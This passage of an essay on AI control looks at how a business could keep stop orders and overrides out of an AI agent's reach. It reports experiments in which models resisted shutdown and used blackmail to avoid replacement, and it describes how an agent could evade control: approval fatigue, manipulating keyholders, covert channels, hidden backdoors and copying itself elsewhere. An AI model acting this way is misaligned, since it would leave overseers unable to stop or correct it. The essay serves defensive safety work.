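Frequent stops could also weaken the quorum, because approving a restart every week after a false alarm would cause approval fatigue. An agent could exploit this by causing several harmless alarms before a real one. The wholesaler might let two keyholders approve a restart that leaves the agent's permissions unchanged, and keep the three-person quorum for overrides. Restarts would be quicker, but the chance that enough keyholders are compromised to approve one would rise from 0.12% to 2.3%. A better remedy is to find out why the false alarms keep happening. Punishing people for honest mistakes would also reduce the number of stops, but it would discourage engineers from stopping the agent when they are right to do so.

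The company has to decide which actions count as stopping. Stopping the fraud monitor removes a restriction on the agent, and a rollback can do the same if it restores the agent's access to a bank account. If a single keyholder could do these things, the agent would only have to persuade one person. The one-person rule should cover only actions that leave the agent with less power.

Some overrides are urgent, such as letting the agent buy elsewhere after a warehouse fire. The wholesaler can prepare by having a quorum approve three backup suppliers and a spending limit in advance, so that one manager can switch suppliers in an emergency. An attacker who deceived that manager could waste some money on tea from a legitimate supplier, but could not send the money to their own account.

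Becerra Sanchez and colleagues describe another compromise, used in some digital wallets. Someone can request a change, which takes effect after a delay (48 hours in one wallet) unless the current keyholders cancel it. This is convenient when people are hard to reach, but it treats silence as consent. An agent that could hide the notification, or bury it among hundreds of others, would get its change without persuading anybody, so the method suits small changes better than a general override.

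A long stop also puts the quorum under pressure. M&S shut down many of its own systems to contain the attack, and Norman said bringing them back safely was very difficult. The company lost about £10 million in profit for each week it could not sell online. Keyholders facing losses like that may approve a restart before they understand what went wrong. Nick Folland, the M&S general counsel, advised other businesses to make sure they could run on pen and paper. If the wholesaler's staff can take orders by phone for a few days, its keyholders can more easily refuse a restart until they understand the problem.

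## Can an AI system be made not to want to interfere with its override?

Guarded switches, separate backups and quorums are all meant to stop an agent that may try to get past them. Some researchers have tried to remove the agent's reason to try, by choosing goals or training that leave it nothing to gain from interfering. An agent "wants" an outcome if its goals or training lead it to choose actions that bring that outcome about. A machine that only wants to fetch coffee has a reason to protect itself, even without a fear of death, because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

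### An agent that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) examines the conditions under which a robot would prefer to leave its off switch working. In the game, the robot moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell a human what it plans and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Let U be what the planned action is worth to the human, with switching off worth 0. The robot's goal is to benefit the human, but it doesn't know U for certain. Its choices are worth:

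- Acting at once: E[U]
- Switching itself off: 0
- Waiting for the human: E[max(U, 0)]

E means the average over the possibilities as the robot sees them. The last line uses max(U, 0) because a human who knows U will allow a good action and stop a bad one.

Suppose the wholesaler's agent is considering a large order of tea. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the order would gain the company $10,000 and a 40% chance that it would lose $10,000. Ordering at once is worth, on average, 0.6 × $10,000 − 0.4 × $10,000 = $2,000. If the agent asks the manager, and she always decides correctly, she approves the order if it would make money and blocks it if it would lose money. Asking is therefore worth, on average, 0.6 × $10,000 + 0.4 × $0 = $6,000. The agent does better by asking, so it has no reason to disable the manager's power to refuse.

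Managers make mistakes, however. If she decides wrongly with probability p, whether the order is good or bad, asking is worth:

0.6 × (1 − p) × 10 − 0.4 × p × 10 = 6 − 10p

This is more than 2 only while p is below 0.4. If the agent were 95% sure that the order was good, it would ask only if the manager made mistakes less than 5% of the time. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, an agent that leans towards acting will ask only if it thinks the manager is less likely than itself to be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot should sometimes overrule people. They note that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

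*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot might hold. But the result still depends on strong assumptions. The agent must aim at the human's benefit, so an agent that simply earns points for orders placed has no reason to ask. It must also remain uncertain about U, because the advantage of asking shrinks towards zero as it becomes surer. And the manager must know what she is approving. If the agent writes her reports, she is usually unsure of its plans, a case that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left for later work.

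A system can also be uncertain and still resist override, if its uncertainty doesn't cover the mistake its designers made. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a machine whose goal is to maximise people's internal satisfaction. The machine might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would learn from people's reactions. It would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them, because it would have no doubt about the goal itself, which is what its designers got wrong.

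### Paying an agent not to care

Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. As a small test case, they considered an agent with a shutdown button and asked for a way of scoring outcomes that would make it:

1. Shut down when someone presses the button.
2. Not try to prevent the press.
3. Not try to cause the press.
4. Build other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands.
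5. Otherwise do its normal work.

The second and third conditions are hard to satisfy together. Suppose the wholesaler's agent scores 100 points for a day's work and 20 for shutting down on request, and there is a 50% chance that the engineer will press the button. The agent's expected score is 60. Hiding a problem from the engineer would lose it 10 points of work but cut the chance of a press to 10%, which would raise its expected score to 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 20 = 83.

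Raising the reward for shutting down to 150 points has the opposite effect. An agent that behaves normally now expects 125 points. If it gives up 10 points of work to cause enough trouble that the engineer is 90% likely to press the button, it expects 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 150 = 144 points.

Utility indifference is an attempt to balance the two rewards exactly. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, introduced it with the example of a guard who sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system that turns on people. A system that would lose by the explosion has a reason to seize the detonator or influence the guard, but one that was indifferent to the explosion would not. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the agent receives extra compensation whenever someone shuts it down:

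compensation = E[score for normal work, if nobody presses] − E[score for shutting down, if somebody presses]

With the original rewards, this comes to 100 − 20 = 80, so the agent expects 100 points either way. If it hides the problem, its normal work is worth only 90 and its total after a shutdown also falls to 90, so it loses 10 points whether or not it is shut down.

The compensation also removes the agent's incentive to keep its own off switch working. Suppose the agent writes software to control the warehouse's forklifts, and would need an extra minute of programming to make them stop safely whenever it shuts down. Without this feature, a shutdown would go badly and score fewer points, but the compensation would rise to cover the difference. The agent would therefore not spend even that minute. Soares and colleagues proved that it would never give up any points, however few, to make sure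 the machines it builds obey shutdown commands.

Their other objection involves an agent that scores 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5 on average. Suppose the agent can build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so normal work appears to be worth 10. Compensation raises the shutdown case to 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm and in effect collects the reward for heads whichever way the coin lands. An agent that couldn't reach its button might instead do damage after every piece of bad luck to get people to press it.

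Soares and colleagues thought different mathematics might fix the coin problem, but considered the forklift problem harder. They also rejected deducting points for deception, because the agent would then search for ways to mislead people that its designers had not defined as deception. They thought it better to build a system with no incentive to resist than one that has the incentive but cannot act on it. That is good advice for designers, but a company that cannot tell which kind of system it has bought still needs a switch the system cannot reach.

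*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) takes the opposite approach and proposes giving an AI system the goal of being shut down. If the system became able to escape people's control, it would use that ability to shut itself off, which would act as a tripwire. Goldstein and Robinson argue that the risk that it would manipulate people into shutting it down is not so serious. For a company, though, such an agent would have a reason to misbehave, since misbehaving could get it shut down.

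### Learning to ignore interruptions

An agent that learns by trial and error can learn to avoid interruptions even if nobody designed it to. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside before it earns anything. Fetching therefore earns only 0.5 points on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners would rather it went out.

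Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to make the robot learn as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. Some common learning methods, such as Q-learning, already do this. In Q-learning, the robot judges an action by its reward plus the value of the best action available next. If a person forces it to do something else, its estimate of the best action doesn't fall. Sarsa, another method, uses the value of the action actually taken next, so forced actions do lower its estimates, but Orseau and Armstrong showed that a simple change fixes this. They also proved that, with enough exploration, a robot using Q-learning ends up with the same preferences as it would have without interruptions. The interruptions have to be slightly random during training, because if people always stopped the robot at the door, it would never learn what was outside.

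The result applies to an agent whose reward is correct and whose learning is not yet finished, but people often need to stop an agent because its reward was wrong. Also, while an agent that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it has no reason to break its stop button, it has no reason to repair the button if it fails.

### Thornley's theorem and the replies to it

Elliott Thornley, whose theorems Perez cites, asked how general the problem with the button is. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates Thornley's main theorem before criticising how people use it. In the theorem, the agent can leave the button alone or make a press less or more likely. Thornley assumes that the agent plans ahead, prefers a higher chance of a better result, and cares only about results, not about whether it has tampered with the button to get them. Thornley also assumes that its preferences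 are consistent. For example, if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.

Under these assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent a button press if it prefers what it expects without one, and to cause a press if it prefers what it expects after one. It can avoid both only if it has no preference between the two outcomes.

Thornley therefore proposes agents that have preferences only between outcomes of the same length. Such an agent would prefer a good ten-hour run to a bad ten-hour run, but have no preference between a ten-hour run and a one-hour run. This lack of preference is more robust than the exact balance of utility indifference. Someone who values two jobs exactly equally will take whichever pays a dollar more, but someone who cannot rank a career in music against one in medicine won't be swayed by a dollar.

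Thornley and colleagues, led by Carissa Cullen, have trained agents this way in simple grid games, where the agents collect coins and can press a button to make the game longer. They measured neutrality by how evenly an agent chose between the available lengths:

neutrality = −Σ Pr(length) × log₂ Pr(length)

With two lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, and one that always chooses the same length scores 0. The trained agents scored close to the maximum and collected nearly as many coins as they could in the time they had.

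Thorstad's main practical objection is that a neutral agent gives up reward. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 100. An ordinary agent always chooses the long game, while a neutral one chooses it half the time and averages 50.5 coins. The loss grows without limit as coins are added to the long game. Cullen and colleagues know that their measure of usefulness ignores this loss. The loss should matter less for the wholesaler if the company decides how long each job runs and the agent rarely gets to choose, but an agent that randomly abandoned half its jobs would be hard to sell.

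Thorstad also doubts that the theorem makes dangerous systems hard to shut down, because a request to shut down gives an agent new information. People who urgently want it to stop may have seen a danger it missed, much as in the off-switch game. The request can therefore change what the agent prefers, just as a dog that would rather eat something it found in the street may prefer to drop it once its owner says so. An agent that cares about people's wishes would also mind having tampered with its shutdown button after they asked it to stop, which contradicts Thornley's last assumption.

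Another theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, implies that most goals consistent with an agent's training could favour avoiding shutdown in a new situation. Thorstad replies that this ignores what training teaches about new situations, since a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino one either.

These are good reasons not to treat the theorems as predictions about every AI system. But Thorstad is concerned with agents that would cause an existential catastrophe after an emphatic warning. The wholesaler worries about something much smaller, that an agent might ignore a stop order to finish the month's accounts, which an agent can do even if it cares a good deal about people's wishes.

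### What current models do

Palisade Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems and announced a shutdown partway through. By Thorstad's account, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the instructions told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction brought its rate down to 2%.

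Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction mattered more. *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025) reports their similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which only immediate compliance counted as success. The model complied in 7% of runs when it had no warning, and in 84% when the instructions said it should allow a shutdown. When the instructions made clear that shutdown took precedence over the maths, it complied in all 1,000 runs. It did so even when told that a newer model would replace it. Given the same instructions, o3 and OpenAI's o4-mini also complied in every run, and all three models complied whenever the shutdown came after they had finished the task.

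Gemini's written reasoning often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the experiment was evidence of a risk of accidents rather than of a survival drive, though they did not rule one out. One of the Palisade researchers agrees that a drive to finish tasks explains much of the behaviour.

Some readers of the DeepMind post thought this missed the point. They argued that shutdown gets in the way of almost any task, so a model that resists to finish its maths is doing what theorists predicted. One commenter argued that people can forbid each bad shortcut as they think of it, but more capable models will find others. A defender of the DeepMind view replied that if people can set a model's goals in plain language, they can also tell it that obeying a shutdown always comes first. On that view, the real danger is a goal that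 the model acquires in training and carries from one task to the next.

Some evidence suggests that models can resist replacement even without an assigned task. In an Anthropic test with a fictional scenario, most models used blackmail to avoid being replaced even when they had no explicit goal. Anthropic could not tell how much of this came from a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning or suspicion of the test. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), a study of a very small model, warns that choosing to stay on in a test doesn't demonstrate a motive.

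The largest recent experiment found much lower rates. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into records of programming work and ran 63,000 tests on seven models. The models could ask for a check of the request's digital signature before deciding whether to comply. They failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any single model, at 11.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in all three sets of tests.

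The signature check probably explains part of this. In smaller runs without it, Qwen's rate on the harder tasks was 47.5% and Fable 5's was 23%, up from zero. Biyani and colleagues also hid false stop requests in the files the models were reading. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Fable 5 obeyed one and Qwen none. A model that cannot check who sent a request will either ignore some genuine requests or obey some forged ones.

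In the developer sessions, about 61% of the failures came after a signature check had confirmed to the model that the request was genuine. Some models responded that the task came first or was nearly finished. One treated a budget warning and an order to stop as a reason to work faster.

Even at the best rates, a company running many agents faces a substantial risk that one will ignore a stop order. If each of 200 copies independently had a 0.3% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.997²⁰⁰, or about 45%. The experiment also measured only what models do after a stop request arrives, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending one would have scored perfectly.

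The wholesaler can still use these findings with little effort. It should tell its agent that a stop order takes precedence over every task, and give the agent a way to verify the order. It should then test the agent on its own kind of work, because the rates differed a lot between settings.

### What the companies ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (January 2026) traces most unsafe behaviour to a model's flawed values, limited knowledge or lack of wisdom. Because training might leave Claude with bad values that neither it nor Anthropic has noticed, the document says Claude should generally put safety first when its aims conflict. For now, that means not undermining appropriate human oversight. Claude may still disagree openly or refuse to take part in something it considers wrong.

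Anthropic's approach resembles the off-switch game, except that Anthropic doesn't want Claude to recalculate each time whether to cooperate. A model that deferred only when it thought people were more reliable than itself would stop deferring once it became confident in its own judgment, and a model with subtly bad values could be very confident.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) reports that the new version adds a principle that models should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes OpenAI as calling faithfulness to human intent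 "the foundation of this approach".

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice. He complained that many of the new examples had obvious answers and so taught little about hard cases. A hard case might be a shutdown order that arrives halfway through a bank transfer.

People disagree about which company has the better approach. A commenter on *Claude's new constitution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described a worry that long-term goals make it easier for a model to decide that it must subvert oversight for the greater good. A model that only follows the day's instructions lacks that reason to subvert oversight, but it is more useful to somebody who has stolen the manager's key. The wholesaler would probably like an agent that always obeys a stop order but questions an odd request to lift a restriction,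 and neither approach rules that out.

Neither document can show that training has produced the behaviour it describes. Biyani and colleagues measured low rates for both companies' models, which is encouraging, but their experiment wasn't designed to identify the cause.

### An override hidden inside the model

A developer could also train an override directly into a model, so that a secret phrase makes it stop whatever it is doing. The one real advantage is that the trained response remains in the model if somebody copies it to another computer, where the original company's switches no longer work.

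Security researchers call a hidden response of this kind a backdoor, and normally try to keep it out. Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues showed how hard that can be. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), they turn any model h into a backdoored version h′ with the help of a digital signature:

- h′(x) = the output its maker chooses, if the input x contains a valid signature
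- h′(x) = h(x), for every other input

The maker keeps the private key. Anyone else can test the model on as many inputs as they like, but to find one on which h′ differs from h, they would have to forge a signature. The theorem is that no practical test of this sort can tell the two models apart if the signature scheme is secure.

Someone who can read the model's internals might still notice the part that checks signatures. But for certain simpler learning methods, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest developer can hide a backdoor even from someone who has the finished model and all its training data. The developer only needs to tamper with the random numbers used in training. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and does not cover the way companies train large language models.

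The theorem is a problem for anyone who has to trust another company's model. Suppose a developer tells the wholesaler that its model contains a secret stop phrase and nothing else hidden. The wholesaler cannot confirm by testing that the phrase only stops the model, or that no second phrase makes it ignore the payment limits. A government that required a stop phrase in every model would have the same problem.

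A trigger would also act as a master key, which Savage's phone design avoided. The same secret would work on every copy of the model, including those belonging to thousands of other customers. If it leaked, the developer would have to retrain the model and persuade everyone to replace their copies, and could do nothing about stolen copies. If the secret also lifted the model's restrictions, a response obtained by misusing it might look like an ordinary answer.

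A fixed phrase has the same weakness as a password, because the agent can read it whenever somebody uses it. Signing each order with a fresh nonce would solve this, but language models are poor at long exact calculations, so ordinary software would have to check the signature. In Biyani and colleagues' experiment, a separate program checked the order and passed the result to the model. A company with such a program can have it stop the agent directly, without the model's cooperation.

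Anyone who holds a copy of the model can retrain it. A thief might use retraining to remove the model's response to the trigger, as Clipper's users got around a chip in their own hands, and may not need to know what the trigger is. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites 2025 work by Goldwasser and others on removing backdoors without detecting them. These methods help a customer who fears a hidden trigger, but they make the trigger less reliable for a developer who hopes to stop a stolen copy.

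## Can any recovery path stay out of reach of a far more capable system?

So far, the wholesaler has been defending against an agent about as capable as current models. Suppose the company replaces it with one that understands software better than any engineer and people better than any negotiator. Some researchers think no mechanism could reliably control such a system, and part of their argument is much older than AI agents.

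### Leaks that nobody thought of

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to stop a program from passing information to anyone except the customer using it. He worried that a program might secretly send the customer's data to the program's owner. An AI agent that could leak information might send out a password or even a copy of itself.

The program could leak data in an obvious way, such as writing a file that its owner can read later, but other leaks are easy to miss. It could encode data in the bill for its services, or make the computer alternately busy and idle so that another program could read the pattern as ones and zeros. Lampson called the busy and idle pattern a covert channel, because nobody intended it to carry information. He doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. This favours a capable agent,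 which needs only one channel that the designer missed.

Lampson nevertheless argued that confinement was possible. A trusted supervisor program could control what goes into each channel, for example by running the confined program at a fixed pace whatever it is doing. That slows the computer down, so for customers who can tolerate some leakage, Lampson suggested limiting how much information a covert channel can carry instead.

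Such a limit protects large secrets much better than small ones. An agent that can leak one bit a second would need a little over four minutes to leak a 256-bit private key, but about 250,000 years to leak a one-terabyte model. That is another reason to keep private keys off the agent's server.

Confinement is also stricter than a stop order requires, because an agent that leaks the company's prices can still be easy to switch off.

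### Why no program can predict every other program

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued that containing a superintelligence, a system far more intelligent than any person, is impossible even in principle. They assumed, in designers' favor, that people could define harm precisely. A control program would then examine any program and its input, predict whether running that program would harm people, and let it run only if it predicted no harm.

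Their proof relies on the halting problem. Some programs finish and others run forever, and in 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can always tell which will happen. Now imagine a perfect harm checker and give it this program:

1. Search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two prime numbers.
2. When the search succeeds, delete the wholesaler's database.

The program is harmful only if the search ends, so the checker would have to determine whether such a number exists. Anyone could replace the search with a different calculation, so a perfect harm checker would have to solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, so its checker would have to check all of them.

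Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, extended this reasoning to agents that can run code. They showed that a list of approved tools doesn't solve the problem if one of the tools runs other programs. If the wholesaler lets its agent use Python, a programming language, it has in effect approved anything the agent can write in Python. They also compared a person reading a chatbot's messages to a computer running a program. A message, such as the agent's override request to the manager, can be harmless as text and still lead its reader to do something dangerous, and no general method can identify every such message.

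Real computers have limited time and memory, which makes the question answerable but often far too slow to answer. Suppose an agent sees only the last L entries in its record, each a whole number from 0 to B. A tester who can only watch how it responds may need this many observations to be sure that it is safe:

(B + 1)^L + L − 1

With ten entries and a thousand possible values for each, the tester needs about 10^30 observations. At a billion a second, making them would take about 32 trillion years. The tester needs so many because the agent might behave well in every situation but one. Reading the agent's code can help, but Franco and Gershenson proved that no method is fast in every case, given a standard assumption about which problems are hard.

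They also proved that individually safe agents can be dangerous together. The same can be true of the parts of a recovery path. For example, a rollback can make a used override valid again.

### What the proofs leave open

Alfonseca and colleagues consider a control program that must stop harmful programs and permit harmless ones. A stop order doesn't have to make that distinction. When OpenAI's Control Room terminates a job, the inference engine refuses the next request, whatever the job was about to do. Franco and Gershenson's theorem similarly rules out a filter that blocks every dangerous program and nothing else, but a filter that blocks everything is easy to build. The theorems therefore limit the monitor that decides when to stop an agent much more than they limit the switch that stops it.

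They also concern methods that must work for every program. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with busy beavers, tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they halt. No method can identify them at every size, and in 2016 about 40 programs of one small size were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration resolved them all with a computer-checked proof. So people can sometimes work out what a particular program will do, especially a small one.

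*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about AI. It accepts that nobody can verify an arbitrary system, but argues that designers can build systems from parts already proved correct. One of its designs checks each output before releasing it and substitutes an acceptable one if the check fails. The wholesaler's payment limit works similarly, because the server can refuse a payment without predicting what the agent will do next.

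Their design requires the model to finish each answer, because the check cannot be applied to an answer that never arrives. An agent that keeps calling a model in a loop might never finish, so they propose forcing it to stop after a set number of steps. They acknowledge that this would not make the agent's goals good. But it would give the wholesaler a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on anyone spotting a problem.

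Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They noted that engineers can prove that restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, are safe, but thought this useless for a superintelligence that takes the whole state of the world as its input. That is a good objection to trying to prove the superintelligence itself safe, but the wholesaler needs a proof about its switch, which takes only a few kinds of input.

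### Flaws in the software around the switch

A switch can be simple in theory and still run on complicated software. Heartbleed was a flaw in a widely used program for encrypted connections. The cryptography was sound, but the program failed to check the length of a request, so anyone could read pieces of a server's memory, sometimes including its private keys. The flaw had been in released versions for about two years when researchers disclosed it in 2014.

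A far more capable system would probably find such flaws faster than people can. Suppose the wholesaler's stop button is a web page, and security researchers using AI models discover a critical flaw in the software that runs it. If news of the flaw leaks before a fix is ready, attackers with the same models might exploit it first. The wholesaler would have to choose between leaving the page exposed and taking it offline, possibly just when an engineer needed the button.

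Defenders can use the same models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, explains that the company's strongest models now continually test the containment around its research. This helps most when the defended system is small and rarely changes, because each repair leaves fewer flaws to find. Engineers who change a large system every day may add flaws as fast as the models find them. A test by a weaker model is also weak evidence of what a far more capable one would find.

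In September 2026 an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access, and the company paused training because security upgrades it had made after the Hugging Face break-in proved insufficient (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*).

### What extra intelligence cannot buy

Some defences depend on how much computation an attack requires, rather than on outwitting the attacker. Using the best known methods, a computer that performed a billion billion steps a second would need roughly 11 trillion years to forge a typical modern digital signature. A more intelligent agent would have to do the same calculation unless it found a better method or stole the key.

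A far more capable system might find a better way to break a signature scheme. These schemes rely on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, but nobody has proved that they must be slow to solve, and a far more capable mathematician is the opponent most likely to discover a shortcut. Using several schemes, as Petrie suggests for chips, helps only if one discovery doesn't break them all.

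For its most important stop order, the wholesaler could also keep a sheet of long random codes in a safe, each valid once. Because the codes are random, they have no pattern for the agent to discover. Unlike with signatures, the enforcement point must store the codes to recognise them, so an agent that could read the enforcement point's memory could learn them. But stealing a code would not give the agent any extra power, because the codes can only stop it.

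Cutting the power requires no secret. If the engineer opens a mechanical circuit breaker and the servers have no other power supply, they stop running. However, the agent might persuade the engineer not to open the breaker.

*Can't we just unplug it?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives several reasons why unplugging an AI system might fail. The system may do its damage before anyone can react, or give no sign that it is dangerous. It may have copies elsewhere or be able to make more. It may have weapons or other ways to deter anyone who tries to switch it off. Or people may depend on it too much to give it up. According to the post, this last problem will probably arrive first, as much because some people are emotionally attached to AI systems as because businesses need them.

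For the wholesaler, dependence is also the most ordinary of these problems. Even if the breaker works perfectly, stopping the agent on the day before Christmas would leave two hundred shops without a delivery.

### What a machine-checked proof covers

A formal proof of software starts with a precise statement of what the program should do, called a specification. Someone then writes a mathematical proof that the code always meets the specification, and a separate program checks every step. Such a proof can cover every possible input, whereas testing tries only some.

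In 2009 researchers completed a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, which decides what memory and devices other programs may use. seL4 could keep an agent separate from the program that stops it. Verifying its roughly 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years, a rate of about two lines per person per working day. This slow pace explains why few companies have copied the method.

If an AI system could write such proofs, producing them would take much less work, but the company would still have to check what each one proved.

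The seL4 team proved that the code met a detailed specification. Suppose an AI system proves only that the wholesaler's program for checking orders cannot crash with a memory error. That rules out an important class of flaws, but the program could still accept last month's override. The wholesaler would also need a proof about orders, keys and nonces.

Proofs that take less work would matter for recovery paths because an enforcement point can be small. A company will hesitate to change even one line of proven code if the proof takes years, but if an AI system can produce a new proof in days, the company can repair the code and prove it again. The AI system that writes the proof doesn't have to be trustworthy, since the checker will reject a false step. The company must still read the specification itself, because a dishonest AI system could prove something true but useless.

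A proof about software also assumes that the hardware works as described. In 2014 researchers showed that repeatedly reading certain rows of some memory chips could change bits in neighbouring rows. A program could therefore alter data it had no permission to write, and no proof about the software alone would have revealed this. The wholesaler can reduce the danger by running the enforcement point on a separate computer that shares no memory with the agent.

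A specification can also be wrong or incomplete. Suppose it requires that a stop order halt every program running under the agent's account, and a correct proof shows that the code does this. If the agent set up a nightly script under the database's account last month, that script will still run at midnight and order more tea after the stop order. A short specification makes such a gap easier to see, but someone still has to think of scripts running under other accounts.

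Finally, no proof covers the people who give the orders. If the agent misleads the manager into signing an override, even code proven correct will carry it out.

### The weakest part of the wholesaler's defences

The wholesaler's recovery paths combine several kinds of protection, and greater intelligence threatens some more than others:

| Protected by | Part of the recovery path | What a far more capable agent might do |
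|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Signatures on stop orders and overrides | Discover a faster way to forge them |
| Proof | The code that checks orders and carries them out | Exploit faulty hardware or a gap in the specification |
| Physics | The circuit breaker and disconnected backups | Run somewhere else, or persuade someone to reconnect them |
| Procedure | Replacing lost keys and testing backups | Wait for a busy day when staff skip a step |
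| Human judgement | Deciding when to stop the agent, let it resume or lift a restriction | Mislead the people who decide |

Judgement is the weakest part. For an illustration, suppose the code has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that the agent can exploit. Give the agent a 17% chance of persuading a quorum to approve an override, as in the earlier calculation based on people who received warnings about manipulation. If the two chances are independent, the probability that at least one attack works is:

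1 − 0.95 × 0.83 ≈ 21%

If a proof cuts the chance of a usable flaw to 0.1%, the total falls only to about 17%. For an agent more persuasive than any tested so far, 17% could be far too low. The wholesaler should still fix the code, because an agent that can bypass it doesn't need to persuade anyone. After that, more work on the code would achieve little.

One remedy is to limit what the agent can tell the keyholders, much as Lampson suggested narrowing a covert channel. Suppose the request form lets the agent choose one of 100 restrictions, one of ten durations and one of eight reasons, with no space for comments. That allows only 8,000 possible requests, or about 13 bits of information. The company can decide which ones it would never approve before the agent claims that any of them is urgent. The agent can still choose when to ask, and might let stock run low so that a request looks reasonable.

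The company can also limit how much an agent could gain by persuading the keyholders. It could ask its bank to refuse payments above $50,000 a day unless two directors visit a branch to change the limit. An agent that persuaded all five keyholders would still have access to only $50,000 a day. If a warehouse burned down, the same limit might delay a legitimate purchase until the branch opened.

Stopping the agent depends less on judgement, because any one keyholder can do it, but somebody has to notice that something is wrong. The wholesaler could instead halt the agent every Sunday, whether or not it looked suspicious, while staff counted the crates and compared the total with the database. They could then base their decision to restart it on their own count. This doesn't help much if the agent does its damage on Monday, so the wholesaler would still need to monitor it during the week.

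A company can therefore put the mechanism of a stop order largely out of the agent's reach if it pays for separate hardware and accepts some interruptions. It cannot do the same for an override that depends on someone believing the agent's account of events. Nobody has proved that an agent could persuade every keyholder, but no known proof or physical barrier rules it out.

### When a copy is running somewhere else

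All these protections apply to an agent running on the wholesaler's servers. If a contractor copies the model, or the agent gets a copy onto a rented computer, the engineer's stop order may work as designed and still stop only the original. The copy doesn't need the company's electricity and never contacts the company's enforcement point.

Copying a large model takes time. A terabyte takes a little over two hours over a gigabit-per-second connection. If the company caps outgoing traffic at a megabit per second, it takes about three months, which gives staff a reasonable chance of noticing. The cap helps much less if anyone can download the same model, because then only the agent's memory and instructions have to leave. Five megabytes of text would take 40 seconds under the cap.

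The wholesaler can still limit what a copy of the agent does in the company's name. It can cancel the agent's passwords and signing keys and tell the bank and suppliers to refuse the agent's orders. The copy may go on running, but it can no longer spend the company's money. The company should list these accounts in advance and keep the list where the agent cannot edit it. These steps protect the wholesaler better than they protect everyone else, because the copy might find other ways to get money.

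### Emergency response

Until recently, researchers wrote much more about preventing a loss of control than about responding to one. In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published several studies of emergency planning, and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published a response plan. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, builds on this work to ask which measures would suit which emergency.

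Sometimes no human or machine intends the harm. Thousands of AI purchasing agents might react to one another's orders until they emptied a country's warehouses. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for such accidents, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. A breaker should disconnect the agents even if it fails, and it should be easy to reset once people understand what happened.

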